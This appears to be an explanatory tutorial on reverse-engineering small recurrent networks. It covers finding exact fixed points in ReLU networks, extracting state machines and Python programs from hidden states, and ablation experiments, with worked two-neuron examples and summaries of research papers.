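For a ReLU network, algebra can replace the optimiser. Choose an activation pattern, and let D be its on-off matrix, as before. A fixed point with this pattern has to satisfy

(I − D W_hh) h = D W_hi x

where I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary system of linear equations. Its solution is a real fixed point only if, when we put it back into the update, the neurons we assumed to be on are the ones that turn on.

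With the input held at 1, the two-neuron example network has four patterns to check:

| Neurons assumed on | Solution | Neurons the update turns on | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| 0 | (1/2, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | (0, −1/2) | 0 | No |
| 0 and 1 | (1/3, −1/3) | 0 | No |

There is one fixed point, with eigenvalues of −1 and 0. The −1 means the state doesn't settle there. If the state starts at zero, it alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 0).

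A network with d neurons can require solving 2^d of these systems. That is 65,536 for the 16 neurons of M(16,10), which a computer can solve easily, but about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. With the input at zero, a full list of fixed points would still reveal little about M(16,10). The network has no constant terms, so if h is a fixed point, every positive multiple of h is one too. Fixed points other than the origin exist only if one of the matrices I − D W_hh has no inverse. The idealised running-maximum pair meets this condition, but trained weights almost never will, since a change from 1 to 0.98 is enough to break it. An exact search finds every fixed point, but it misses slow points, which serve the same function.

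It is more useful for networks with constant terms. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) showed how to reduce the number of patterns to check when the recurrent matrix has low rank, meaning that its output varies in only a few dimensions, R, whatever the activations are. All the fixed points then lie in an R-dimensional space, and each of the N neurons cuts this space in two. Counting the regions as for the AlgZoo networks gives at most 1 + N + C(N,2) + … + C(N,R). With 128 neurons and a rank of 2, there are at most 8,257 patterns to check instead of 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸). For a fixed rank, the maximum number of patterns grows roughly as N^R.

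The alternative is a guided search such as SCYFI, which Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues introduced in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023). It starts from a random pattern and solves the equations for that pattern. If the solution implies a different pattern, it tries that one next, and after enough failures it starts again at random. In the table above, each of the three wrong patterns leads to the right one in a single step.

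SCYFI can also find cycles by choosing a pattern for every step of the cycle. There are about 2^(dk) combinations for a cycle of k steps, but in tests on two-neuron networks the number it had to try grew only linearly with k. In a network trained to imitate a recorded rodent neuron, it found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. Eisenmann and colleagues also ran it on networks during training, and traced sudden jumps in the loss to moments when fixed points or cycles appeared, vanished or changed stability. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) presents a later algorithm that finds the boundaries between sets of starting states that lead to different long-term behaviour.

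Every fixed point SCYFI returns is exact, but the list can be incomplete. Pals and colleagues compared it with their full search on a network with 17 fixed points, which had learned to keep outputting an angle after a brief cue. Given the same number of matrix inversions as the full search, SCYFI generally missed some of the fixed points over 20 runs. It did better when they restricted its guesses to patterns the network could reach. They suspect that random starts tend to lead to the same few patterns. They acknowledge that SCYFI can be faster for some networks, and that a full search takes too much computation when the rank is large.

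### When the input keeps changing

Fixed points require a constant input, but an AlgZoo network receives a new number at every step. Each number has its own fixed points, and the state updates only once before they change.

A network that settles very fast can track a moving fixed point. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over many internal steps. Its fixed point moves at every step, and the state follows one step behind, close to the fixed point's previous position. The spectral radius of the Jacobian (the size of its largest eigenvalue) has a median of only 0.15, which is consistent with fast settling.

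The paper's control was an untrained version of the network, which also had a spectral radius below 1 at every fixed point, with a median of 0.05. The attraction therefore comes from the architecture and isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Other fixed-point studies would benefit from the same control.

In slower networks, the state may be far from every fixed point, so it is unclear which one to linearise around. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, identify this as a weakness of the standard method. Another weakness is that errors build up when the linear approximation runs for many steps, so earlier researchers predicted only one step at a time.

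Their solution is to train the network together with a linear approximation of it and a helper network that chooses the point to linearise around. On the three-bit task, the approximation followed whole runs with much less error than the standard method had for single steps. But the joint training also pushes the network towards behaviour that a linear approximation can capture. The method therefore produces networks that are easier to explain, but it doesn't help with one that already exists, such as M(16,10).

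ReLU networks don't need this, because each step is already exactly linear for a given activation pattern, and so is the product of several steps. If D_t is the matrix D for step t, the state after step s affects the final state, after step T, through

Φ = (D_T W_hh) … (D_(s+2) W_hh) (D_(s+1) W_hh)

This is the same calculation that carried decision directions backwards, except that it keeps the whole map instead of one direction.

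For the running-maximum pair, the fixed points show how the network holds a maximum, and the products of the step matrices also show how it replaces one. With the inputs 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, both neurons are on at the second step, which gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only neuron 2 is on at the third step, which gives rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The product of the two matrices is zero, so the 0.4 has no effect on the final state once the 1.1 has overwritten it. If the first two inputs swap places, only neuron 2 is on at both steps, and the product has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which preserves the 1.1.

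Keane's linear maps for M(16,10) are products of this kind, with one map Φ for each ordered pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Each map covers the steps after both numbers have arrived. The spectral radius of Φ was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the maximum came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second. Keane concluded that the two orders involve quite different dynamics.

The difference is clear, but the radii are easy to overinterpret. Each one describes several steps combined, so if a map with a radius of 2.91 covered eight steps, the growth would be only about 14% per step. Eigenvalues also describe what happens when the same map is applied repeatedly, whereas the network applies each Φ once. A single application can lengthen a vector even when every eigenvalue is zero. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has two eigenvalues of zero, but it maps (1,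 1) to (2, −2), which is twice as long.

Keane's other measurement avoids this problem. Multiplying Φ by the readout gives a map from the earlier hidden state directly to the logits. Keane split this map into parts ordered by size, as Krause and colleagues did with the recurrent matrix. When the maximum came first, the three largest parts accounted for 94 to 98% of the variance in the logits. When it came second, a single part accounted for 87 to 93%. So only one to three of the hidden state's 16 dimensions have much influence on the answer from that point on.

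This result is compatible with Keane's earlier finding that the final states trace the same main spiral in both orders. The hidden state differs between the two orders when the second large number arrives, and different maps can bring different starting states to similar final states.

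## Extracting a state machine or a program

M(16,10) takes real numbers as input, so there are infinitely many possible inputs at each step. Many other small networks take symbols from a short list, such as 0 and 1, so a researcher can track the hidden state through every string up to a given length. If the state keeps returning to a few places, a table of those places and the transitions between them can replace the network.

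### A machine with two states

A finite state machine, or finite automaton, is a table of this kind. It has a fixed list of states, including a starting state. A rule gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol, and every state has an output. The usual example reads bits one at a time and outputs their parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

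| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

Like a finite state machine, a recurrent network moves from state to state, but its states are lists of real numbers, so *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats it as an automaton with infinitely many states. A finite machine can replace the network exactly if the hidden states fall into finitely many groups, where all the states in a group lead to the same outputs whatever symbols come next.

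A small change to the two-neuron example network makes it compute parity. Flip the signs in the second column of W_hh, so that its rows are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and keep the input weights of 1 and −1:

h0' = ReLU(x − h0 − h1)

h1' = ReLU(h0 + h1 − x)

At most one of these is positive, so the new activations add up to the absolute difference between x and the old sum. When both are bits, that difference is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they aren't, which is the parity rule. The sum starts at 0, so it equals 1 whenever the number of 1s is odd.

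Running this network on every short string produces only three hidden states:

| Hidden state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The last two states have the same output and the same next states, so they can be merged. The result is the parity machine. The network has separate states for a count that the latest bit made odd and one that was already odd, but this doesn't affect its answers.

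In a trained network, two hidden states are rarely exactly equal, so the researcher has to decide which ones to treat as the same. The usual procedure is to run the network on many strings, save the hidden state after every symbol, group similar states, and record which group each one leads to after each symbol. A standard algorithm then merges groups that behave alike, a step called minimisation, which never changes the machine's outputs. Finally, the researcher compares the machine with the network on longer strings.

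### Clustering, merging and asking questions

The oldest way to group the states is clustering, which C. Lee Giles and colleagues introduced in the early 1990s. A common version, k-means, sorts the saved states into k groups, each around a centre. For each group and input symbol, the most frequent transition becomes the rule. Clustering is simple, but the researcher has to choose k in advance, and the extracted machine is wrong if a group mixes saved states that belong to different machine states.

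One remedy is to split a group when the same symbol leads from it to different places too often. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) did this in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* to extract machines that inflect real words, such as turning "run" into "runs". The machine for Akan was right on 97.5% of test words, close to the 100% of a handwritten machine. The one for Tagalog was right on only 38%, against 78% for the handwritten one. They trained their networks with a penalty that encourages machine-like dynamics, so the successes don't show that ordinary training produces such tidy states.

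State merging starts with too many states and combines them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, built a tree with a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. They then merged two states if the network gave the same answer for both and its hidden states for them pointed in nearly the same direction. The merges create loops, which let the machine process strings that weren't in the sample.

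The tests used the Tomita languages, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings made from two letters. The networks had 100 tanh neurons, and each tree came from 300 strings, each ten letters long. Both k-means and state merging recovered the right machine for the first six languages. On the seventh, state merging averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the exact machine in three of five runs. The k-means machine shrank to a single state and was right 57% of the time.

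The tolerance for merging states can determine whether the extracted machine is correct. One Tomita language consists of "ab" repeated any number of times. With a loose tolerance, Merrill and Tsilivis got a machine that accepted only the empty string. With a strict one, they got a correct machine with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. Merging too little is therefore safer than merging too much, because minimisation can remove redundant states but can't separate states that were wrongly merged. Merrill and Tsilivis's similarity measure would also need changing for ReLU networks that store quantities, because it ignores the length of the hidden state vector and would treat (1, 0) and (100, 0) as identical.

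*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to choose strings according to what is still unknown about the network. L* tests whether the network accepts particular strings, then proposes the smallest machine that fits the results. A separate step must then find a string on which the machine and the network disagree, or confirm that there is none.

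Weiss and colleagues could not check the proposed machine against the network on infinitely many strings, so they compared it with a second, rough machine built by grouping the network's hidden states. When the two machines disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, L* used the string to improve it, and if the rough machine was wrong, they split one of its groups. Every counterexample given to L* therefore shows a real mistake in the proposed machine. But the two machines can agree with each other and still differ from the network.

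This method recovered all seven Tomita languages from GRU networks in under two seconds each. An older method cuts each neuron's range into equal intervals. On networks that had learned slightly larger machines, it often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

The counterexamples can also reveal errors in the network. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method couldn't extract a good machine from this network in 400 seconds, but within seconds it found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such mistake in the same 400 seconds.

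### How a network learns parity

Extracting a state machine repeatedly during training can show when a network stops memorising answers. Van Rossem and Saxe (*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, 2025) trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons to output the parity of all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits. After each pass through the data, they gave every string its own state, then merged states that were closer together than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

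The machine had few states at first, because small random weights put all the strings close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. This tree fits the training data but gives no rule for an eleventh bit. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the machine could process strings of any length, and the network's error fell at all the longer lengths at once. The network stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

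Training doesn't directly reward the network for handling longer strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings require the same outputs and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other string's state closer to that one's state reduces the error. Their mathematical model predicts that two states merge only if they require the same outputs for every continuation and the strings that led to them are long enough. It also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights.

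The results fit these predictions. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. As the amount of data and the size of the initial weights varied, accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. The extracted machines showed whether a network had memorised the data or learned a general rule. Training accuracy couldn't show this, because the networks on both sides of the boundary fitted the training data.

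A fixed merging threshold could produce the same pattern if all the states moved closer together, but the average distance between states never fell during training, which rules this out. Results were similar with tanh neurons and with random machines of up to seven states. However, the model covers only pairs of nearby states and leaves out network-wide effects.

The final machine had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the parity machine. In the model, states that belong to short strings often never merge, which also explains the extra states. Redundant states are therefore a normal result of training, and two networks can learn different machines for the same task.

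### From hidden states to Python

A table of states becomes unwieldy if the network stores numbers. A state machine that keeps a total between 0 and 1,000 needs 1,001 states, but a program can store the total in one variable. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates the step from states to programs.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that does the task perfectly on a large test sample. These networks are more flexible than AlgZoo's because a small feedforward network computes each new hidden state. MIPS then simplifies the weights. If the update is linear, you can transform the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to match without changing the outputs. This allows a much broader range of changes than rescaling ReLU neurons, which also preserves the outputs. MIPS chooses a transformation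 that makes the parts of the hidden state affect each other as little as possible, then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

Simplification can greatly change the program that MIPS produces. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced a program full of constants like 480 and 472. With simplification, it produced a program that stored the last five inputs in five variables and output their sum.

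MIPS next looks for an integer code for the hidden states. Suppose a network with one hidden number visits 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each state is 0.2 + 1.5k, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then work with k instead of the activation. In several dimensions, it similarly looks for a regular grid. If the states form 4 or 8 tight clusters instead, it labels each cluster with 2 or 3 bits, trying every possible labelling and keeping the one that gives the shortest program.

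With these codes, MIPS builds a table of the next state for every observed state and input. It then looks for a formula that reproduces the table, by fitting Boolean logic or a linear equation, or by trying every expression of up to six symbols. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop. For parity, the loop contains the line

next_a = a ^ b

where a is the stored bit, b is the new one, and ^ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the bits differ. For binary addition, MIPS recovered the method taught in school, with one variable for the output bit and another for the carry.

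The program extracted for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. A programmer would not normally write it this way, but it shows that the network stores the total negated and with an offset. A program fitted only to inputs and outputs couldn't have shown that.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from example lists, solved 30, but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. This comparison is from January 2024 and is now outdated. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can work directly from the weights of networks like these.

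MIPS's success rate also varied widely by type of task. Going by the benchmark's labels, it solved 17 of the 18 tasks suited to linear equations and 10 of the 15 suited to Boolean logic, but only 5 of the 27 that needed the general formula search. It failed on the running maximum, even though that network had just one hidden number. Michaud and colleagues attribute many failures to noise, which puts a few wrong integers in the table and leaves no exact formula to find. Other networks stored information in continuous variables, which MIPS can't represent.

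### What a match proves

For any task that a finite machine can do, the smallest such machine is unique. Every network that computes parity correctly therefore yields the same two-state machine after minimisation, however its neurons work. The minimised machine describes the task, so we learn more about the network from the states before minimisation. In the hand-built parity network, for instance, only the three-state table shows that the network distinguishes two kinds of odd count.

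A MIPS program is better evidence about the inside of a network, because its variables come from the hidden state. But MIPS transforms that state first, so a variable may not correspond to any neuron. The program's formula gives the result of each update but doesn't show how the feedforward network computes it. To show that the network uses the program's variables, a researcher has to change the network's activations, for example by substituting activations from another run.

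Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that their extracted adder is correct for all ten-bit numbers. The proof applies to the program and not to the network, which they had tested on batches of 65,536 samples. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so running the network on every pair would show whether it is also correct for numbers of that length.

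Agreement on longer strings is harder to establish. If two finite machines with m and n states agree on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings. The hand-built parity network has three states, so comparing it with the two-state machine on every string of up to three bits is enough to prove that they always agree. This doesn't apply to a trained network whose states are only approximately equal.

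Suppose training had given the parity network recurrent weights of 0.99 and −0.99 instead of 1 and −1, and the network outputs "odd" when its activations add up to more than 0.5. On strings of up to ten bits, the sum stays within 0.09 of the correct bit, so extraction with a reasonable tolerance would give the exact parity machine. The network is right on every string of up to 69 bits. But after a 1 followed by 69 zeros, the sum has shrunk to just under 0.5, and the network incorrectly outputs "even".

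Trained networks can fail in a similar way. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained networks with a linear update on strings of 32 symbols. For each symbol, the update reflects the hidden state in a chosen direction and adds a vector that depends on the symbol. On parity, the networks were perfect at the 32nd symbol but no better than guessing by the 512th. When Howe removed the added vector after training, all five parity networks worked at the 512th symbol too. They had learned the parity machine, but the added vector disrupted its output on long strings. A researcher who extracted that machine would have described part of the network correctly but mispredicted the network's behaviour on long strings.

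Van Rossem and Saxe tested up to 10,000 bits, which makes this kind of failure much less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anselmi's proof for the two-neuron adder covers strings of every length, so no such failure is possible there.

Some tasks, such as checking whether parentheses balance, can't be done by any finite-state machine, because the machine would have to remember how many parentheses are open, and that number has no upper limit. When Weiss and colleagues extracted machines from networks trained on this task, each machine was right up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to a depth of eight. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that a network wrongly accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting machines with counters from LSTMs, which can learn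 to count.

Real-valued inputs cause a similar problem. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts machines that can read inputs from an infinite set, but a machine with finitely many states can't remember an arbitrary real number exactly. The two-neuron example network has to be in different states after a first input of 0.5 and a first input of 0.6, because a second input of 0.55 requires a different answer in each case. The same is true of any two different first inputs, so the network needs infinitely many states.

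A finite machine can still come close. If it rounds both numbers to intervals of width 0.1, it needs about 80 states to remember a first number between −4 and 4. It has to guess only when both numbers fall in the same interval, so it would be right on about 98.6% of Gaussian pairs. Narrower intervals would improve the match but lengthen the machine's transition table, which still wouldn't show that the network subtracts one number from the other.

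## Removing neurons to test what they do

The variables in an extracted program may match a network's hidden states even if the network doesn't depend on them. One way to check is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, running the rest of the network as usual, and seeing what goes wrong. Ablation takes only a few lines of code, but it involves several choices that can determine whether a neuron looks vital or useless.

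### Choosing what to remove

The simplest replacement value is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. A ReLU neuron does take the value zero naturally, but being off can itself carry information. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation, which removes its variation but keeps its usual level. Resampling uses the neuron's activation on another input, chosen at random, so its values are realistic but no longer fit those of the other neurons.

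Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that removing a neuron can do damage. Deletion takes away information the network needed, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the neuron contributed, so they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with the constant that does the least damage. Any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing.

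The excess can be large. Li and Janson removed components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, during a task that required it to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation.

A researcher also has to decide how many neurons to remove and for how long. Removing one neuron tests whether the network can work without it when all the others remain, and removing a group can reveal a function that its members share. Removing a neuron at every step tests whether the network needs it at all, while removing it at a single step can show when the network needs it.

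Researchers can also cut only some of a neuron's outgoing weights. Those in W_hh affect later hidden states, and those in W_oh affect the answer directly. They can measure the effect of a cut by accuracy or by the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest other logit. Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, but the margin also falls when the network gives the same answer less decisively.

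### Removing half of the two-neuron network

Suppose we hold neuron 1 of the two-neuron example network at zero throughout. Neuron 0 still stores the first number, x0, if it is positive, but no neuron stores x0 if it is negative. After the second step, neuron 0 holds x1 − max(x0, 0), or zero if that is negative. The logits are neuron 0's final value and its negative.

The network therefore correctly picks position 0 when x1 is positive and larger than x0, which is true of 3/8 of Gaussian pairs. On the other 5/8, both logits are zero, so accuracy depends on how the code breaks ties. If ties go to position 0, as in NumPy's argmax, the network is also right on the 1/8 of pairs where x0 < x1 < 0, and accuracy is 50%. If ties go to position 1, it is also right on the half of pairs where x1 is smaller, and accuracy is 87.5%.

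The result also depends on when we remove the neuron:

| When neuron 1 is zero | Accuracy, ties to position 0 | Accuracy, ties to position 1 | Average margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At both steps | 50% | 87.5% | 25% |
| After the first step only | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |
| At the last step only | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Removing neuron 1 after the first step tests its role in storage. The network then compares x1 with max(x0, 0), so it answers incorrectly only when x0 < x1 < 0. Removing neuron 1 at the last step tests its role in the output. When position 0 is the correct answer, this changes nothing because neuron 1 is already off. When position 1 is correct, both neurons are off and the logits tie. In this network, the two tests are equivalent to cutting neuron 1's recurrent weights and its readout weights, respectively, because the readout applies only at the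 end.

Depending on the tie rule, accuracy in the last-step test falls by 50 percentage points or not at all. The rule also makes two neurons with equivalent, mirror-image roles look unequal. When ties go to position 0, removing neuron 1 at both steps leaves 50% accuracy, but removing neuron 0 leaves 87.5%. Using the margin avoids this problem, but the average margin doesn't show which inputs the removal affects.

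Removing neuron 1 after the first step causes errors only when both numbers are negative, and removing neuron 0 causes them only when both are positive. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. They look for it because, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, showing that damage to one region affects one function isn't always conclusive.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting neuron 1 to its mean of about 0.56 at the last step gives 84.5% accuracy, while setting it to 0.001 gives 99.97%. The constant 0.001 is enough to break ties correctly, and neuron 0 handles the other cases because it is on exactly when position 0 is right. Li and Janson's optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without a neuron's information, which can differ from what the neuron does in the intact network. By that standard, neuron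 1's final activation is almost worthless for accuracy, even though it is what raises the logit for position 1 in the intact network.

### Six neurons that trigger a switch

Torre and colleagues used ablation to confirm a mechanism they had already worked out from a network's activity and weights. Their networks imitate hidden Markov models, which are random processes with a few hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to another with fixed probabilities, and produces an observable output with probabilities that depend on the state.

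Their simplest model has two hidden states and three possible outputs. At each step, it has a 5% chance of switching state. One state gives the first output 99% of the time, the other gives the third output 99% of the time, and both give the second output the rest of the time.

Torre and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 150 neurons to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. The hidden-state update is deterministic, so they supplied randomness by feeding in 100 new Gaussian numbers at every step. No step has a single correct output, so the training loss compared batches of the network's sequences with batches from the hidden Markov model.

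Without noise, every run settled at the same fixed point, so the network was not switching between two stable fixed points, one for each hidden state. With noise, the network's state moved around a closed orbit, and more noise made the orbit wider. The orbit had two slow regions, one for each hidden state, with fast passages between them.

To see where the noise mattered, Torre and colleagues started many runs from the same state with different noise. The runs spread apart if they started in a slow region but stayed close together if they started in a fast passage. So noise determines when the network leaves a slow region but has little effect on its path after that.

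Torre and colleagues then looked for neurons that might start the passage from one slow region to the other. They found two groups of three, one for each direction, and called them kick neurons. Before ReLU, the input to each group was strongly negative in one slow region, close to zero near the exit, and positive during the passage to the other region. A small amount of noise near the exit could therefore turn the neurons on.

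The weights suggested how this worked. Neurons within a triplet excite each other and inhibit the other triplet. Two larger populations, about 70 neurons in total, accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one triplet, and inhibits the other population and the other triplet. Torre and colleagues found similar wiring in networks trained on chains of three to five hidden states and on a model in which any of three states could follow any other.

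The ablation test ran the two-state network for 60 steps, both intact and altered, from the same starting states and with the same noise. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current slow region, as did removing the noise input to the population that drives them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the matched intact runs did switch, and a process with a 5% chance of switching at each step would go 60 steps without switching in only about 5% of runs.

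When Torre and colleagues doubled the kick neurons' activity, or the noise drive from the population, the network still switched, but its state overshot the other slow region. As a control, they manipulated neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations. The kick neurons kept their noise drive, and the network continued to switch.

These methods support each other because they would fail for different reasons. The activity alone could mean that the kick neurons respond to a switch that something else causes. The weights show a route by which the kick neurons could cause a switch, but that route may have little effect when the network runs. Silencing the kick neurons shows that the network needs them to switch, but many kinds of damage might stop a network from switching. The control makes it less likely that the network is just fragile, and cutting the noise drive had a matching result,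 which supports the proposed route from noise to population to kick neurons.

Zero is also a fair replacement here, because a triplet is normally off while the network waits in the region the triplet helps it leave. Doubling is less natural, since it may push the neurons beyond their usual range. The controls don't rule out that removing other small groups would also stop the switching.

### Almost every neuron in M(16,10) matters

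Keane found that removing almost any neuron from M(16,10) dramatically lowers its accuracy. The network therefore uses its neurons, including the 11 that ARC didn't solve, but we learn very little about what each one does by removing it.

In ARC's idealised weights, for example, neurons 2 and 4 together store the running maximum, and neurons 6, 7 and 1 depend on them. If we hold neuron 2 at zero while the network reads 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, neuron 4 takes the values 0.4, 0.7 and 0, so the pair's sum ends at 0 instead of 1.1. Those three neurons then receive the wrong maximum. The drop in accuracy combines all of these failures, and it would look much the same if neuron 2 did some other essential job.

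A more informative test would use ARC's formulas to predict the inputs on which an ablation should barely change the output. After the last number, neuron 6 should be off whenever that number is positive and larger than all the earlier ones except the one just before it. On those sequences, about one in nine, zeroing neuron 6 at the last step should barely change the logits. If the logits changed substantially, the formula would be wrong, even if it fitted well on average.

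The damage also does not show that the task requires 16 neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation tests a network that was trained with the neuron present. A network trained with fewer neurons might still learn the task.

candle-mi automates a systematic version of this experiment for AlgZoo's recurrent networks. It zeroes each neuron at every step and measures the change in accuracy, then does the same for each pair, which for 16 neurons means 120 pairs. Each pair receives an interaction score:

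interaction = change for the pair − (change for one + change for the other)

A score near zero suggests that the two neurons matter independently. A negative score means that removing both lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, as when either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. A positive score means that removing both lowers accuracy by less than that sum, often because accuracy has little further to fall after the first removal.

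That last problem could easily arise with M(16,10). If removing either of two neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 40%, their separate losses would add up to 110 points, but removing both could reduce accuracy by at most 95. The score would be positive whatever the relationship between them. Measuring the margin, or weakening the neurons slightly instead of removing them, would leave more room to detect an interaction.

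### How redundancy hides a neuron's role

Neurons may matter even if removing any one of them does no harm. Suppose the two-neuron network gains a third neuron that copies neuron 1, and the outgoing weights of both copies are halved. The logits stay the same on every input. Removing either copy at the last step leaves accuracy at 100%, however ties are broken. Removing both brings back the ties, and if they go to position 0, accuracy falls to 50% and the interaction score is −50 points.

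Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither broke it. In a related case, a backup component has an effect only once the main one is removed, so removing the backup alone would not reveal it.

Measuring the average margin can help reveal the effect of the copied neuron. Removing one copy at the last step reduces the margin by 25%, and removing both reduces it by 50%. Mueller acknowledges that effects in neural networks usually add up like this, so each cause has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, and in a large group of redundant neurons, each neuron's effect can be too small to pass.

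Mueller also recommends adding activity where there is normally none. If we set neuron 1 of the original two-neuron network to 10 at the last step, the network outputs "position 1" on almost every Gaussian pair. This shows which answer the neuron promotes, even under the tie rule that makes removing it look harmless. Torre and colleagues' doubling test is similar, but it amplifies existing activity.

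Researchers need a way to choose which groups of neurons to remove, because even 16 neurons form 65,535 possible groups, too many to test in practice. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) studies a kind of recurrent network with 50 hidden units, whose task is to tell stimuli apart by their timing. Removing any single unit did no significant harm, and the two units whose removal did the most harm weren't part of the sequence of activity that seemed to keep time. Removing units in order of their oscillation frequency was more informative. The network stayed accurate without the 20 or so fastest units, but did far worse when removal started with the slowest.

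If many neurons share a variable, it may make more sense to remove a direction than a set of neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that changing a single unit in a language model barely affected its predictions, even though the feature the unit detects was in use. For a direction a of unit length, the altered state is

h − (a · h) a

which removes that component from every neuron at once. Using the average of a · h to put back a typical amount gives the equivalent of mean ablation.

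### Influential neurons and small parts of the weights

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, removed directions, neurons and parts of the recurrent matrix from a network, and each test showed something the others did not. The network has 512 ReLU neurons and controls a simulated animal on a track 200 units long. The animal earns a reward if it stops between 95 and 105. Its speed varies at random, and on half the trials no signal marks the reward zone, so the network has to work out the animal's location by adding up its speeds.

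The two largest principal components of the activity formed a loop that encoded location. Hawes and Nolan fixed these components at values that normally correspond to a particular place. The animal never stopped when the values corresponded to places far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they corresponded to a place at the zone or just before it. This is good evidence that the network uses these components to decide when to stop.

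Smaller components mattered too. The sixth accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at its average cut the reward on unmarked trials by 93%. The third, which encoded speed, seemed important only when speeds differed from those in training.

To measure a single neuron's influence, Hawes and Nolan gave the network a fixed series of inputs at constant speed. They set the neuron's recurrent output to zero but left its link to the output layers intact, then measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. They call this distance the displacement score. It measures only the neuron's influence on later hidden states, whereas an ordinary ablation would also remove its direct effect on the decision to stop.

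Neurons with similar activity, or similar weight in the main components, often had very different displacement scores. Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping point predictably by changing fewer than 2% of the neurons, at most ten, when they chose neurons by their effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their weight in a principal component. A plot of the activity can therefore show correctly what the population encodes but still be a poor guide to which neurons to remove. The displacement score can also mislead, because it comes from removing one neuron at a time and would be low for a neuron with a duplicate.

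Like Krause and colleagues, Hawes and Nolan also split the recurrent matrix into 512 simple parts ordered by size. At the training speeds, the five largest parts were enough to earn more than 75% of the reward, but earning more than 99% took at least 224 parts. When Hawes and Nolan halved the speeds, even a network with 128 parts earned nothing on unmarked trials.

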